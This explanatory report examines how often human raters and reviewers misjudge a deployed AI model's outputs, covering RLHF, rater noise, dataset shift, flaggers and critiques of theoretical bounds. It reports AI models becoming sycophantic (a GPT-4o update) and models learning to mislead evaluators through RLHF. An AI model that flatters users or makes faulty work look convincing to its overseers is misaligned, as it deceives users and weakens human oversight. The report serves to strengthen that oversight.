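# Estimating how often a deployed AI model meets cases its overseers would misjudge

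## What is the misjudged share, and why estimate it?

The misjudged share of a deployed AI model is the fraction of its traffic on which people cannot be relied on to judge the model correctly. Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human preferences, and use human ratings to decide whether a new version is fit for release. Both practices work as long as the ratings track what the developer cares about. In some kinds of conversation the ratings do not, and a developer who knew what share of live traffic those conversations made up would know how far to trust the ratings.

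### How human judgements train and check a model

Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the steps. The developer first fine-tunes a language model on good example answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a reward model that scores each prompt and answer to predict the raters' preferences. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In one example, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added a reminder to check recent sources, and the rater preferred the second answer.

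The standard formula linking scores to preferences is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score. A consistent mistake by the raters goes straight into r. Suppose that on some kind of question raters prefer the worse answer 70% of the time. The best-fitting scores then put the worse answer ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and further ratings of the same sort only pin down that wrong number more precisely. Raters who merely guess produce a gap of zero, which is useless for training but does not push the model the wrong way.

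Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers still give human feedback a central role in training but now also use synthetic data generated from written specifications. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company checks a model before release with automated evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, and A/B tests in which a small group of users tries the new version while the company tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) names task completion and user disapproval as common measures for agents, which are models that take actions such as running code.

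A *case* is one prompt together with the model's response, or one agent action in its context. An *overseer* is anyone whose judgements of cases are used to train or check the model, usually a rater, a user or a reviewer.

### Wrong compared with what?

An overseer can be wrong only relative to a better judgement, the *reference judgement*, which may come from an expert panel, a test that someone can run, or an outcome that is already known. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two kinds. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer to a reading question was correct, and the answer key came from three to five people with no time limit. For computer programs, evaluators had ten minutes and the reference was a set of automatic tests, 34 per problem on average. Judgements of that quality cost too much for large-scale training, so developers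 use the overseers' judgements instead. But on tasks that are hard to check, human approval "does not indicate correctness", according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

The reference can also be wrong. If an expert panel makes the same mistakes as the raters, a count that relies on the panel will omit those mistakes. Some cases have no reference. When a user asks for a poem and likes it, the user's taste is the standard, and it is hard to see what it would mean to misjudge the poem.

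A *misjudged case* is one that falls in the region where overseers' judgements are unreliable when compared with the reference judgement. An overseer can still get such a case right by luck, or get a case outside the region wrong through carelessness. Someone has to choose the cut-off for unreliability. For example, a developer might count a kind of case as misjudged when overseers contradict the reference more than a third of the time. Raising the cut-off to one half would make the region smaller. The *misjudged share*, α, is the fraction of deployment traffic that falls in the region. The symbol comes from *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), which uses it for the share of contexts on which feedback is systematically biased.

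### What the share leaves out

It is easy to mistake α for the rate of wrong judgements. The two are related by

rate of wrong judgements = α × (error rate inside the region) + (1 − α) × (error rate outside it).

Suppose, with invented figures, that α is 2% and that overseers misjudge 60% of cases inside the region and 5% of cases outside it. The total error rate is then 1.2% + 4.9% = 6.1%, and four-fifths of the errors come from outside the region. If α doubles to 4%, the total rises to 7.2%. It also rises to 7.2% if α stays at 2% and the error rate outside the region goes from 5% to 6.1%. Someone who tracks only the total cannot tell these two changes apart, and they need different remedies. A second rater catches many of the ordinary slips outside the region but helps little inside it, where most raters make the same mistake.

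α also differs from the rate at which the model misbehaves. It includes a correct proof that raters reject because it looks odd, but not a rude reply that every user marks down. When Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, they found severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. That rate doesn't determine α, because it doesn't measure how often users would fail to notice the problem or how often they misjudge other kinds of conversations.

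The share α depends on the model as well as on its users, because a case includes the response. Gaikwad defines the biased region on contexts alone, which in a chat assistant would mean prompts. That is too narrow here, since the same prompt can lead to an answer anyone can check or to one whose fluent argument hides a mistake. Sharma and colleagues expect the patterns they measured to vary between providers, both because models respond differently to identical requests and because they attract different people.

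Wen and colleagues have figures for how the response affects misjudgment. On one set of reading questions, their evaluators erred on 40.8% of a model's answers before RLHF and on 48.2% afterwards. However, the training behind those answers had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the reward model never saw the story. In the one setting they re-ran, with a newer model and the faults fixed, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, but they did not repeat the human ratings. The original figures are therefore decent evidence that people judge some responses to the same questions less accurately than others, but poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes responses harder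 to judge. Because accuracy depends on the response, an α measured on last month's model may not hold for this month's, even if the users are the same.

### A flagger, and an example in numbers

No developer can get reference judgements for every conversation. An easier method is to use a *flagger*, a classifier that marks cases as likely to be misjudged. Its *hit rate*, τ, is the fraction of misjudged cases that it marks, and its *false-flag rate*, φ, is the fraction of well-judged cases that it marks.

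A hypothetical assistant has a million conversations a month. Its developer collected and examined feedback on a set of cases, the *source data*, and found a misjudged share of 2%. The flagger has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-flag rate of 0.03. A million conversations with the same mix as the source data would divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged | 14,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
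| Well-judged | 29,400 | 950,600 | 980,000 |
| Total | 43,400 | 956,600 | 1,000,000 |

The flagger marks 4.3% of source traffic. On *deployment data*, the cases the model now meets in use, it marks 5.0%, or 50,000 conversations a month. Chance variation over a million conversations is only about 0.02 percentage points, so something has changed. Neither figure is the misjudged share, though. About two-thirds of the flags in the table fall on well-judged cases, and what the extra 6,600 flags imply about α depends on what kind of change produced them.

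### Three ways for traffic to change

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) states that estimating the new share is impossible without an assumption about how the data changes. Statisticians have names for the usual assumptions. Here, x stands for the observable features of a case and y for whether it is misjudged.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of cases, p(x), changes, but the chance that a given case is misjudged, p(y|x), does not. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives the example of Twitter raising its length limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. Tweets grew longer, but what made a tweet favourable to a politician stayed the same. Similarly, the assistant might get more tax questions and fewer recipe requests, while any given tax question remains as likely to be misjudged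 as before.

In *label shift*, the misjudged share, p(y), changes, but misjudged and well-judged cases each look the same as before, so p(x|y) stays fixed. Lipton and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector built in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of X-rays as pneumonia. More people are ill, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August.

*Concept shift* is a change in p(y|x). González and colleagues point out that moving a threshold causes it. If a clinic lowers the blood pressure that counts as high, some patients change category even though their bodies haven't changed. Here the most likely cause is a change in the overseers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a tired overseer who quickly approves an agent's plan because the rationale is fluent, when an alert overseer would have held the same plan back. The overseer's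 tiredness turns the plan into a misjudged case.

How to interpret the 5.0% depends on the kind of shift. Under label shift, the hit rate and false-flag rate carry over from the source data, so the extra flags must come from extra misjudged cases. Under covariate shift, those rates can change. If the new tax questions are mostly well-judged but resemble misjudged ones, a false-flag rate of 3.7% instead of 3.0% explains the whole rise with α still at 2%. Concept shift can be worse, because a flagger that uses only the cases can't detect changes in the overseers. If the overseers tire while the traffic stays the same, α rises but the flagger still flags 4.3% of cases.

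It is not obvious whether covariate shift or label shift better describes misjudgement. Lipton and colleagues associate label shift with problems where the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Misjudgement seems to work mostly the other way, with the subject, length and polish of an answer causing the overseer to err. This suggests covariate shift, although label shift would make the arithmetic much easier.

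### What a developer would do with the number

One use of the estimate is deciding where to send expert review. An expert who picks source conversations at random finds one misjudged case in every fifty, while one who picks from the flagged pile finds about one in every three. The second rate depends on the misjudged share, α, and would fall to about one in ten if α were 0.5% and the flagger stayed the same. The developer can also use the share to work out how many misjudged cases the flagger misses, which is 6,000 a month in the table.

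The estimate also helps in deciding when to collect new feedback and how much traffic to search for it. A rise in α is a reason to collect more, though more ratings from the same overseers will not help where those overseers are wrong. Gaikwad calculates how many comparisons are needed in a simplified model, where two rival accounts of good behaviour differ on the biased region and each comparison gathered there points to the right one with probability ½ + ε. With ε = 0.1, cutting the expected loss to a tenth of what is at stake takes about 115 comparisons. Finding that many cases with a perfect flagger requires searching 115/α conversations, or roughly 5,800 at α = 2%. With a hit rate of 0.70, it requires at least 8,200. Halving α doubles both numbers.

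The share also limits how far approval ratings can mislead. If users approve of 85% of conversations and α is 2%, correcting every judgement inside the region could move the approval rate by at most two points. That is tolerable for a single rating but may not be for a comparison between two versions, since a new version that wins an A/B test by one point could owe its entire win to cases that users misjudge. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the result. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout, because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people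 and endorsing their doubts and anger. With an estimate of α for the candidate version, the company could have checked whether the users' preference was larger than misjudged cases alone could explain.

But it would have needed the right α. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and Sharma and colleagues caution that rated conversations differ from general traffic and may be problematic more often. Judging an approval rating requires the misjudged share among rated conversations, which in the example may not be close to 2%.

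## How often, and on what kinds of case, do overseers misjudge?

Overseers make many mistakes, but the idea of a misjudged share depends on them making the same mistakes as one another, in kinds of case that someone could recognise. If mistakes fell evenly across all traffic, a flagger would have no region to mark, and the obvious remedy would be more ratings per case. The evidence that overseers share recognisable mistakes is fairly good for plausible-looking work with hidden faults, and weaker for ordinary preferences between chat responses.

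### Noise, disagreement and shared error

When one person judges the same case twice and gives different answers, the difference is random noise. When people each answer consistently but differ because they want different things, they disagree over values. Overseers make a shared systematic error when most of them give the same answer and that answer differs from the reference judgement.

Adding raters reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most raters tend to make. Suppose that each rater gets a certain case wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five raters is then wrong 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 less than 2%. If each rater is instead wrong 70% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 84% of the time and a majority of 25 is wrong 98% of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*,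 apply the same reasoning to reward models. They hypothesize that strain on raters who do distressing work pushes many of their judgements in the same direction, but they have no data on this yet. They have better evidence for a bias towards agreement, citing an earlier analysis of preference data in which responses that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred.

Disagreement over values is harder to classify. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each rater can be consistent. The winner of a vote among them is only the most common preference, and the other raters aren't wrong unless the developer adopts a reference judgement, such as a written policy. Such cases don't belong in the misjudged share, though an estimate based on split votes would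 include them. Guessing is a borderline case. With a cut-off of one third, a kind of case on which raters do no better than a coin toss counts as misjudged, although guesses do less damage in training than a shared mistake does.

### Asking the same rater again

Noise is the easiest of these to measure, because measuring it requires no reference judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-duplicate items that the same person had scored in two public datasets: PRISM, in which people score models' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. Both use scales of about 100 points. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

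The PluriHarms figure is too high as a measure of noise. In four of the seven pairs of prompts it comes from, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should have scored them differently. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of the differences exceeded 15 points and 17% exceeded 30, which is still a lot. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a reworded version of the same request. In PRISM, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, presumably because there was nothing in it to have a preference about.

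This noise may not average out to the right answer. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the data don't show that the consistent raters were right. Some of the link between consistency and higher ratings could also come from the scale, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained little or none of the inconsistency, which makes it hard to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

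Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters keep a preference for even a few seconds. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. On half of the trials, a new page then showed them the response they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice. On four trials per person, Wu secretly showed the rejected response instead. Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, participants missed 87% of the swaps.

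The result is good evidence that many of these preferences were weak, but it provides little evidence about whether they were correct. The 91% is not an error rate, because the experiment had no reference judgement and a normal training pipeline would have recorded the participant's first click, which the swap did not change. Participants also had to notice the swap from memory, since the justification page displayed only one response. About a third of the written justifications (34.5%) described the response that the person had originally chosen, so some trace of the choice remained even where the person raised no objection. Another 21% praised features that only the response swapped in had.

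In the same experiment, participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, when coin tosses would match on 50%. This figure is less striking but closer to what a developer needs. The dataset's creators had reported about 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. Noise, differing values and mistakes all reduce agreement, and these percentages don't show how much each contributes.

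### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Frequent rater errors may lower a reward model's accuracy only slightly, so a developer could miss them. Wu tested the effect of such errors by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random part of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then measuring how often the reward model agreed with the original labels on 8,552 other pairs. For a small model with 86 million parameters, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the training labels were swapped, by 2.5 points at 20% and by 4.5 points at 30%. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved when 16% of labels were swapped for the small model, and when 33% were swapped for a model with two billion parameters.

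Wu's description of accuracy as virtually unchanged is a little strong. With half the labels swapped, the small model lost 17.4 points and did no better than chance, so a loss of 4.5 points is about a quarter of its accuracy above chance. A developer could still miss the loss, because they would have no model trained on clean labels to compare with, and an accuracy a few points lower would look like the ordinary difficulty of the task. They couldn't detect the problem from the reward model's own scores either. When Wu used a model trained with half the labels swapped to choose the best of up to 64 responses, its scores for the chosen responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but a reward model trained on clean labels rated those choices no better than random ones.

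Where the wrong labels fall also matters. Swapping 30% of the labels at random reversed about 20% of the small model's preferences on the test pairs. Making the same number of swaps only among the pairs whose reward-model scores were closest reversed 40%. Raters are plausibly least reliable on close pairs, so assuming that errors are spread evenly may understate the damage.

Even the targeted test makes mistakes easier to detect than they would be in practice, because Wu corrupted the training labels but not the test labels. A mistake that raters share would appear in both, so a reward model that had learned the mistake would be marked correct for repeating it.

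### Giving raters the means to check

If raters err partly because they can't check what they are reading, better tools should improve their labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had the same annotators label three similar batches of preference pairs under different conditions, then compared the resulting reward models. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 1.1 points when they also had notes on the task type and on what a good answer would need. It rose by 3.2 points under the full protocol, which required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and a language model to run code, and let them consult other strong models as long as they made the final decision themselves.

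The batches by themselves accounted for differences of up to 0.6 points, so the unaided annotators may have added nothing. In a separate test, language models curating the data alone added only 0.1 points, so their help probably does not explain the whole gain from the full protocol. The comparison does not yield an error rate, because benchmark scores are only a proxy for label quality. It also does not show whether the tools removed noise or mistakes the annotators had in common, or break the gain down by kind of case. But search engines and running code help mainly with facts and programs, so those are the natural places to look for cases that raters misjudge when they work without tools.

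### Plausible work with hidden faults

The clearest evidence of clustering comes from experiments in which the researchers knew the right answer. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. For each person, the agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the checks but broke a stated requirement. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Of 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, participants left 43 (61%) unresolved. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

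In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required checks, such as by testing an example or asking the agent to review its own code. But only 35 of the tasks included a targeted check that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant saw the evidence and misread it. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

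Results varied widely around the 61% average. Participants resolved the silent defect 75% of the time in the billing task and 8% of the time in a task called Conflicts. A vote among several reviewers would probably have caught the billing defect and would almost certainly have passed the Conflicts one. With a cut-off of one third, the Conflicts defect counts as a misjudged case and the billing defect does not, although both are silent defects in short Python functions. Results also differed by skill, with self-described beginners resolving 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people.

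People who oversee web agents have similar trouble. In the second of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm reviewed tasks finished by an agent that operates a web browser. They saw the agent's work in one of three summary formats, and their judgements were checked against answers from an existing benchmark. Depending on the format, they judged the agent's answer correctly 83% to 100% of the time when it was right, but 39% to 65% of the time when it was wrong. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants recognised the smallest share of wrong answers with the flowchart, the format that emphasised the process most, though the three formats used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

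For their third study, the researchers built a better display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It sped up the work but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display raised their average confidence in those mistakes from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

For example, one task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

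These experiments don't show whether the faulty output pulls people towards the wrong answer or merely fails to alert them. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that bears on this question. It describes its 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI on each one. Labels from an existing dataset served as the reference. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on only 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten.

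Half of the participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's advice. The accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so harder recordings are probably not the explanation. The advice changed people's minds for the worse. Committing first did not protect them. In the last block, this group got 52% right after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice before giving any answer. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in that block, every human mistake was one the AI also made. Afterwards, six of the 48 said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly. The results are harder to interpret because the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture in the last block as an extra warning sign, which may have confused some people instead of alerting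 them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of about 200 developers, in which 51% said they had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents produce. Such surveys record what people find hard, and the Python experiment suggests that people are poor at telling when they have failed. Training on human approval may add to the problem by making wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues reported this effect in 2024, but faults in their training runs leave it unsettled.

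### What a flagger could see

Several of these patterns show up in the case itself. A flagger could look for code whose tests don't cover a stated requirement, large changes spread over many files, answers that rest on an assumption the user never made, as with the child's ticket, and responses that echo an opinion in the prompt. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews studies in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it passed its unit tests. A program can also detect those features.

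Some causes of misjudgment lie with the overseer and can't be seen from the case alone. Whether a beginner or an expert reviews the code makes a large difference, and what the reviewer has just seen may matter too. In the Python experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is only suggestive. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to agents, repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A developer could record some of these factors separately. In the Python experiment, stated confidence was nearly useless for predicting whether participants caught a defect, but time spent was informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks whose defects they caught and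 5.8 minutes on the others.

Sometimes an action is approved without anyone judging it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request had given the user too little information to decide (some reports involved both). If a log records automatic approvals as human ones, it contains errors that studies of human judgement would not predict. Developers should remove these entries before making any estimates.

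Even where the marks are visible, most of the work they pick out is usually sound. Suppose that 5% of an agent's code changes (an invented figure) contain a silent defect and that reviewers miss 61% of these. Reviewers then wrongly approve about 3% of all changes, so their error rate on code that passes its checks, taken as a single kind of case, is only a few percent. The changes they misjudge are among the defective ones, which look like the rest. A flagger must therefore either find signs of the defects themselves or flag a lot of sound code, which means a high false-flag rate.

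### Why these rates are not shares of traffic

By the same arithmetic, experiments alone can't establish what share of cases overseers misjudge in deployment. The 61% miss rate applies only to defective cases. If 0.5% of changes had defects instead of 5%, reviewers with the same skill and habits would wrongly approve 0.3% of all changes. Experimenters choose the frequency of faults to suit their statistics. A third of the Python tasks had silent defects, half of the answers in the third web study were wrong, and the heart-sound AI was wrong half the time overall. Few products with fault rates this high would keep their users. The frequency of faults in deployment has to be measured from deployment traffic, and a later section covers those measurements.

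The miss rates may not carry over either, and could be higher or lower in deployment. Participants in an experiment may be more alert than someone approving the hundredth request of the day. In the Python study, they resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had fared. On the other hand, one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have taken more care with a serious one. The choice of tasks may matter even more. Resolution rates ranged from 8% to 75% across six small functions, so the same 36 people could have had a very different average on another six.

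## Can the feedback itself reveal where it is wrong?

Reference judgements are expensive and ordinary feedback is plentiful, so a developer would like to use existing ratings to find misjudged cases. Doing so requires some outside information about the raters' mistakes. A small amount can be enough, but it determines which mistakes the developer can find.

### Two worlds with different right answers

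The two rival accounts of good behaviour in Gaikwad's model describe possible worlds that differ only in the biased region. Suppose raters in this region choose the longer of two answers 60% of the time. In one world, the longer answers there are better, while in the other, the shorter answers are better and raters mistake length for quality. A learner draws cases at random, gets a rater's label for each, and has to work out which world it is in.

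Gaikwad's bounds use six symbols:

- α is the share of cases that fall in the region.
- ε is the strength of the bias. Raters in the region favour one kind of answer with probability ½ + ε, so ε is 0.1 in the example.
- γ is the loss from acting on the wrong account of good behaviour.
- η is the loss that the developer is willing to accept.
- n is the number of cases drawn.
- κ(ε) measures how much one label from the region helps to tell the worlds apart. It is the relative entropy between a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε and one that lands heads with probability ½ − ε, which is roughly 8ε² when ε is small.

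The lower bound applies to any learner that doesn't know where the region is. In the worse of the two worlds, its expected loss is at least

(γ/4) exp(−nακ(ε)).

The upper bound applies to a learner that someone has told where the region is. It can ignore all other cases and go with the majority of the labels inside the region. If each of those labels is right with probability ½ + ε, the majority of m labels is wrong with probability at most exp(−2mε²). Getting the expected loss down to η therefore takes log(γ/η)/(2ε²) labels from the region. Only a fraction α of cases fall there, so the learner has to draw about

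log(γ/η)/(2αε²)

cases to find them.

Suppose α = 0.03, ε = 0.1 and the developer wants to cut the loss to 1% of what is at stake, so γ/η = 100. Then κ is 0.081. Setting the lower bound equal to η gives n = ln(25)/(0.03 × 0.081), or about 1,300 cases. The upper bound gives ln(100)/(2 × 0.03 × 0.01), or about 7,700 cases, of which about 230 fall in the region.

These figures don't support the main claim of *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025). Its abstract says that a learner without the location needs "exponentially many samples" and that knowing the location removes this barrier. But n appears in the exponent of the loss, so the bound allows the loss to shrink exponentially as data accumulates. In the example, halving the minimum loss takes only another 285 cases. Both bounds grow in proportion to 1/(αε²), and the minimum number of cases for the uninformed learner is lower than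 the number sufficient for the informed one, so the two bounds don't show that knowing the location helps.

### Why the labels match in both worlds

A more serious problem is that the lower bound is too optimistic. It relies on the labels being distributed differently in the two worlds. But raters choose the longer answer 60% of the time in both, rightly in the world where length helps and wrongly in the world where it misleads. Moving from one world to the other reverses both the better answer and the direction of the bias, so the distribution of labels stays the same. The chance that a label is *correct* does change, from 60% to 40%, and κ measures that change. But the learner observes only which response the rater chose, and nobody can tell whether that choice was correct without already knowing the answer.

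Gaikwad's definitions have this consequence. In the third version of the paper, posted on 15 September 2025, the two worlds differ in which action is better in the region, but their observable labels match. The correct value of κ is then zero, and the lower bound becomes γ/4 however large n is. A direct argument gives a slightly stronger result. Since the data look the same in both worlds, the learner must choose "longer is better" with the same probability, q, in each. Its expected loss is γ(1 − q) where length helps and γq where length misleads, so at least one of these is γ/2 or more, however many ratings the learner has.

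Telling the learner where the region is doesn't solve this. The upper bound assumes that labels from the region are right more often than not, which is true in only one of the worlds. The learner needs either to know which way the raters lean relative to the truth or to get labels from better raters. In this simplified model, where one kind of answer is better throughout the region, a single reliable reference judgement would be enough.

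There is also a mistake in Gaikwad's treatment of imperfect flaggers. One step assumes that the fraction of flagged cases that truly lie in the region can't be higher than the hit rate, τ. That fraction is

ατ / (ατ + (1 − α)φ),

where φ is the false-flag rate. If φ is zero, every flag is correct and the fraction is 1, even for a flagger that finds only 70% of the region. Elsewhere in the paper Gaikwad uses a sounder count, 1/(ατ) draws on average for each true hit.

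Gaikwad has not tested the bounds. The third version of the paper describes its experiments as a protocol, with placeholders for the results. An earlier version reported small experiments, but they were about how optimisation pressure widens the gap between reward and true value.

### The same problem for behaviour in general

The two worlds are a special case of an older result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could infer what a person wants from their behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

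A second planner, −p, treats any reward function the way p treats its opposite, so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R). Someone who skilfully pursues a goal behaves just like someone who wants the opposite outcome but consistently chooses actions that prevent it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows how the person would behave in every situation, so further observation can't help.

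Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the backwards account, absurd as it may seem. It is hardly more complicated than the true account, since describing it takes the same description plus two minus signs. Other accounts are simpler than the true one, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. The argument depends on measuring simplicity by the length of a computer program. They concede that someone could design a programming language in which the true account is the shortest, though choosing that language would amount to assuming the answer.

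"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that the observer needs assumptions that "cannot be deduced exclusively from observations". People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about when someone is being irrational. A developer can reasonably assume that raters are usually right about recipes, but assuming that raters are right is least safe in the cases the developer is looking for.

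A developer who does know how raters err can learn from their errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that the way people depart from rationality carries extra information about what they want, provided the model of their irrationality is correct. In the example, a developer who knew that raters were wrong 60% of the time could reverse every label in the region and have labels that were right 60% of the time. Instead of trying to locate the errors, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, assume a set of ways in which feedback might be wrong and train for the worst of them. This may make training on doubtful ratings safer, but it doesn't estimate α, and the developer still has to decide which errors to include in the set.

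### Estimating rater error without a reference

Statisticians have long had methods for estimating how often raters are wrong when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979, using doctors' assessments of patients as their example. It first estimates the right answer to each case from the raters' answers, then uses those estimates to calculate each rater's error rates. It then re-estimates the right answers, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

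A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose that three raters are each right with probability a, and that their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is c = a² + (1 − a)². Rearranging gives

(2a − 1)² = 2c − 1.

If each pair agrees on 68% of cases, then (2a − 1)² is 0.36. The positive root, 0.6, means the raters are 80% accurate, and finding this takes no reference judgements. But the negative root, −0.6, fits the same data, and it means the raters are 20% accurate and the true answers are all reversed. The method rules out this second solution only by assuming that raters do better than chance, which is the assumption that separates the two worlds.

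Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests are enough to estimate the tests' error rates if a researcher applies both to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population yields three independent frequencies, and the resulting six match the number of unknowns: the disease rate in each population and two error rates for each test. A developer could try this with user ratings and an automated reviewer on two products. However, the method requires each judge to have the same error rates in both populations, which is doubtful for overseers because their success in the Python experiment varied widely from task to task.

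Both methods also require errors to be independent given the truth, and a misjudged region violates this by definition. Suppose three raters compare answers A and B in 1,000 cases, with A truly better in half of them. In 900 cases, each rater is right 95% of the time, independently of the others. In the remaining 100, again split evenly between A and B, all three make the same mistake. Any two raters agree on 90.5% of the ordinary cases and on all of the shared mistakes, or 91.45% of cases overall. Putting that agreement rate into the formula gives an estimated accuracy of 95.5%, while each rater's true accuracy is 85.5%.

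The shared mistakes make the raters look more accurate, because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. With three raters, the data give no sign of the error, since the false estimate reproduces the frequency of every combination of votes exactly. With five or more, a statistician could notice that some cases attract more agreement than independent raters should produce, but couldn't tell from this whether the raters were wrong, because 100 questions that everyone finds easy would have the same effect as 100 that fool everyone.

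These methods are more useful when the judges fail for different reasons. A user swayed by a fluent explanation and a test suite that runs the code are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason. Two users who read the same explanation may well make the same mistake, as may a language model trained on the preferences of people like them.

### Flaggers built from residuals and disagreement

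Another way to look for bad labels is to compare each one with a model's prediction. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 methods for cleaning preference data, several of which do this. In the reward-gap method, they train eight reward models on a dataset and average, across the models, how far each comparison's chosen answer outscores its rejected one. They then treat the comparisons with the smallest gaps, including negative ones, as mislabelled. The gap acts as a residual, which in statistics is the difference between an observation and a model's prediction.

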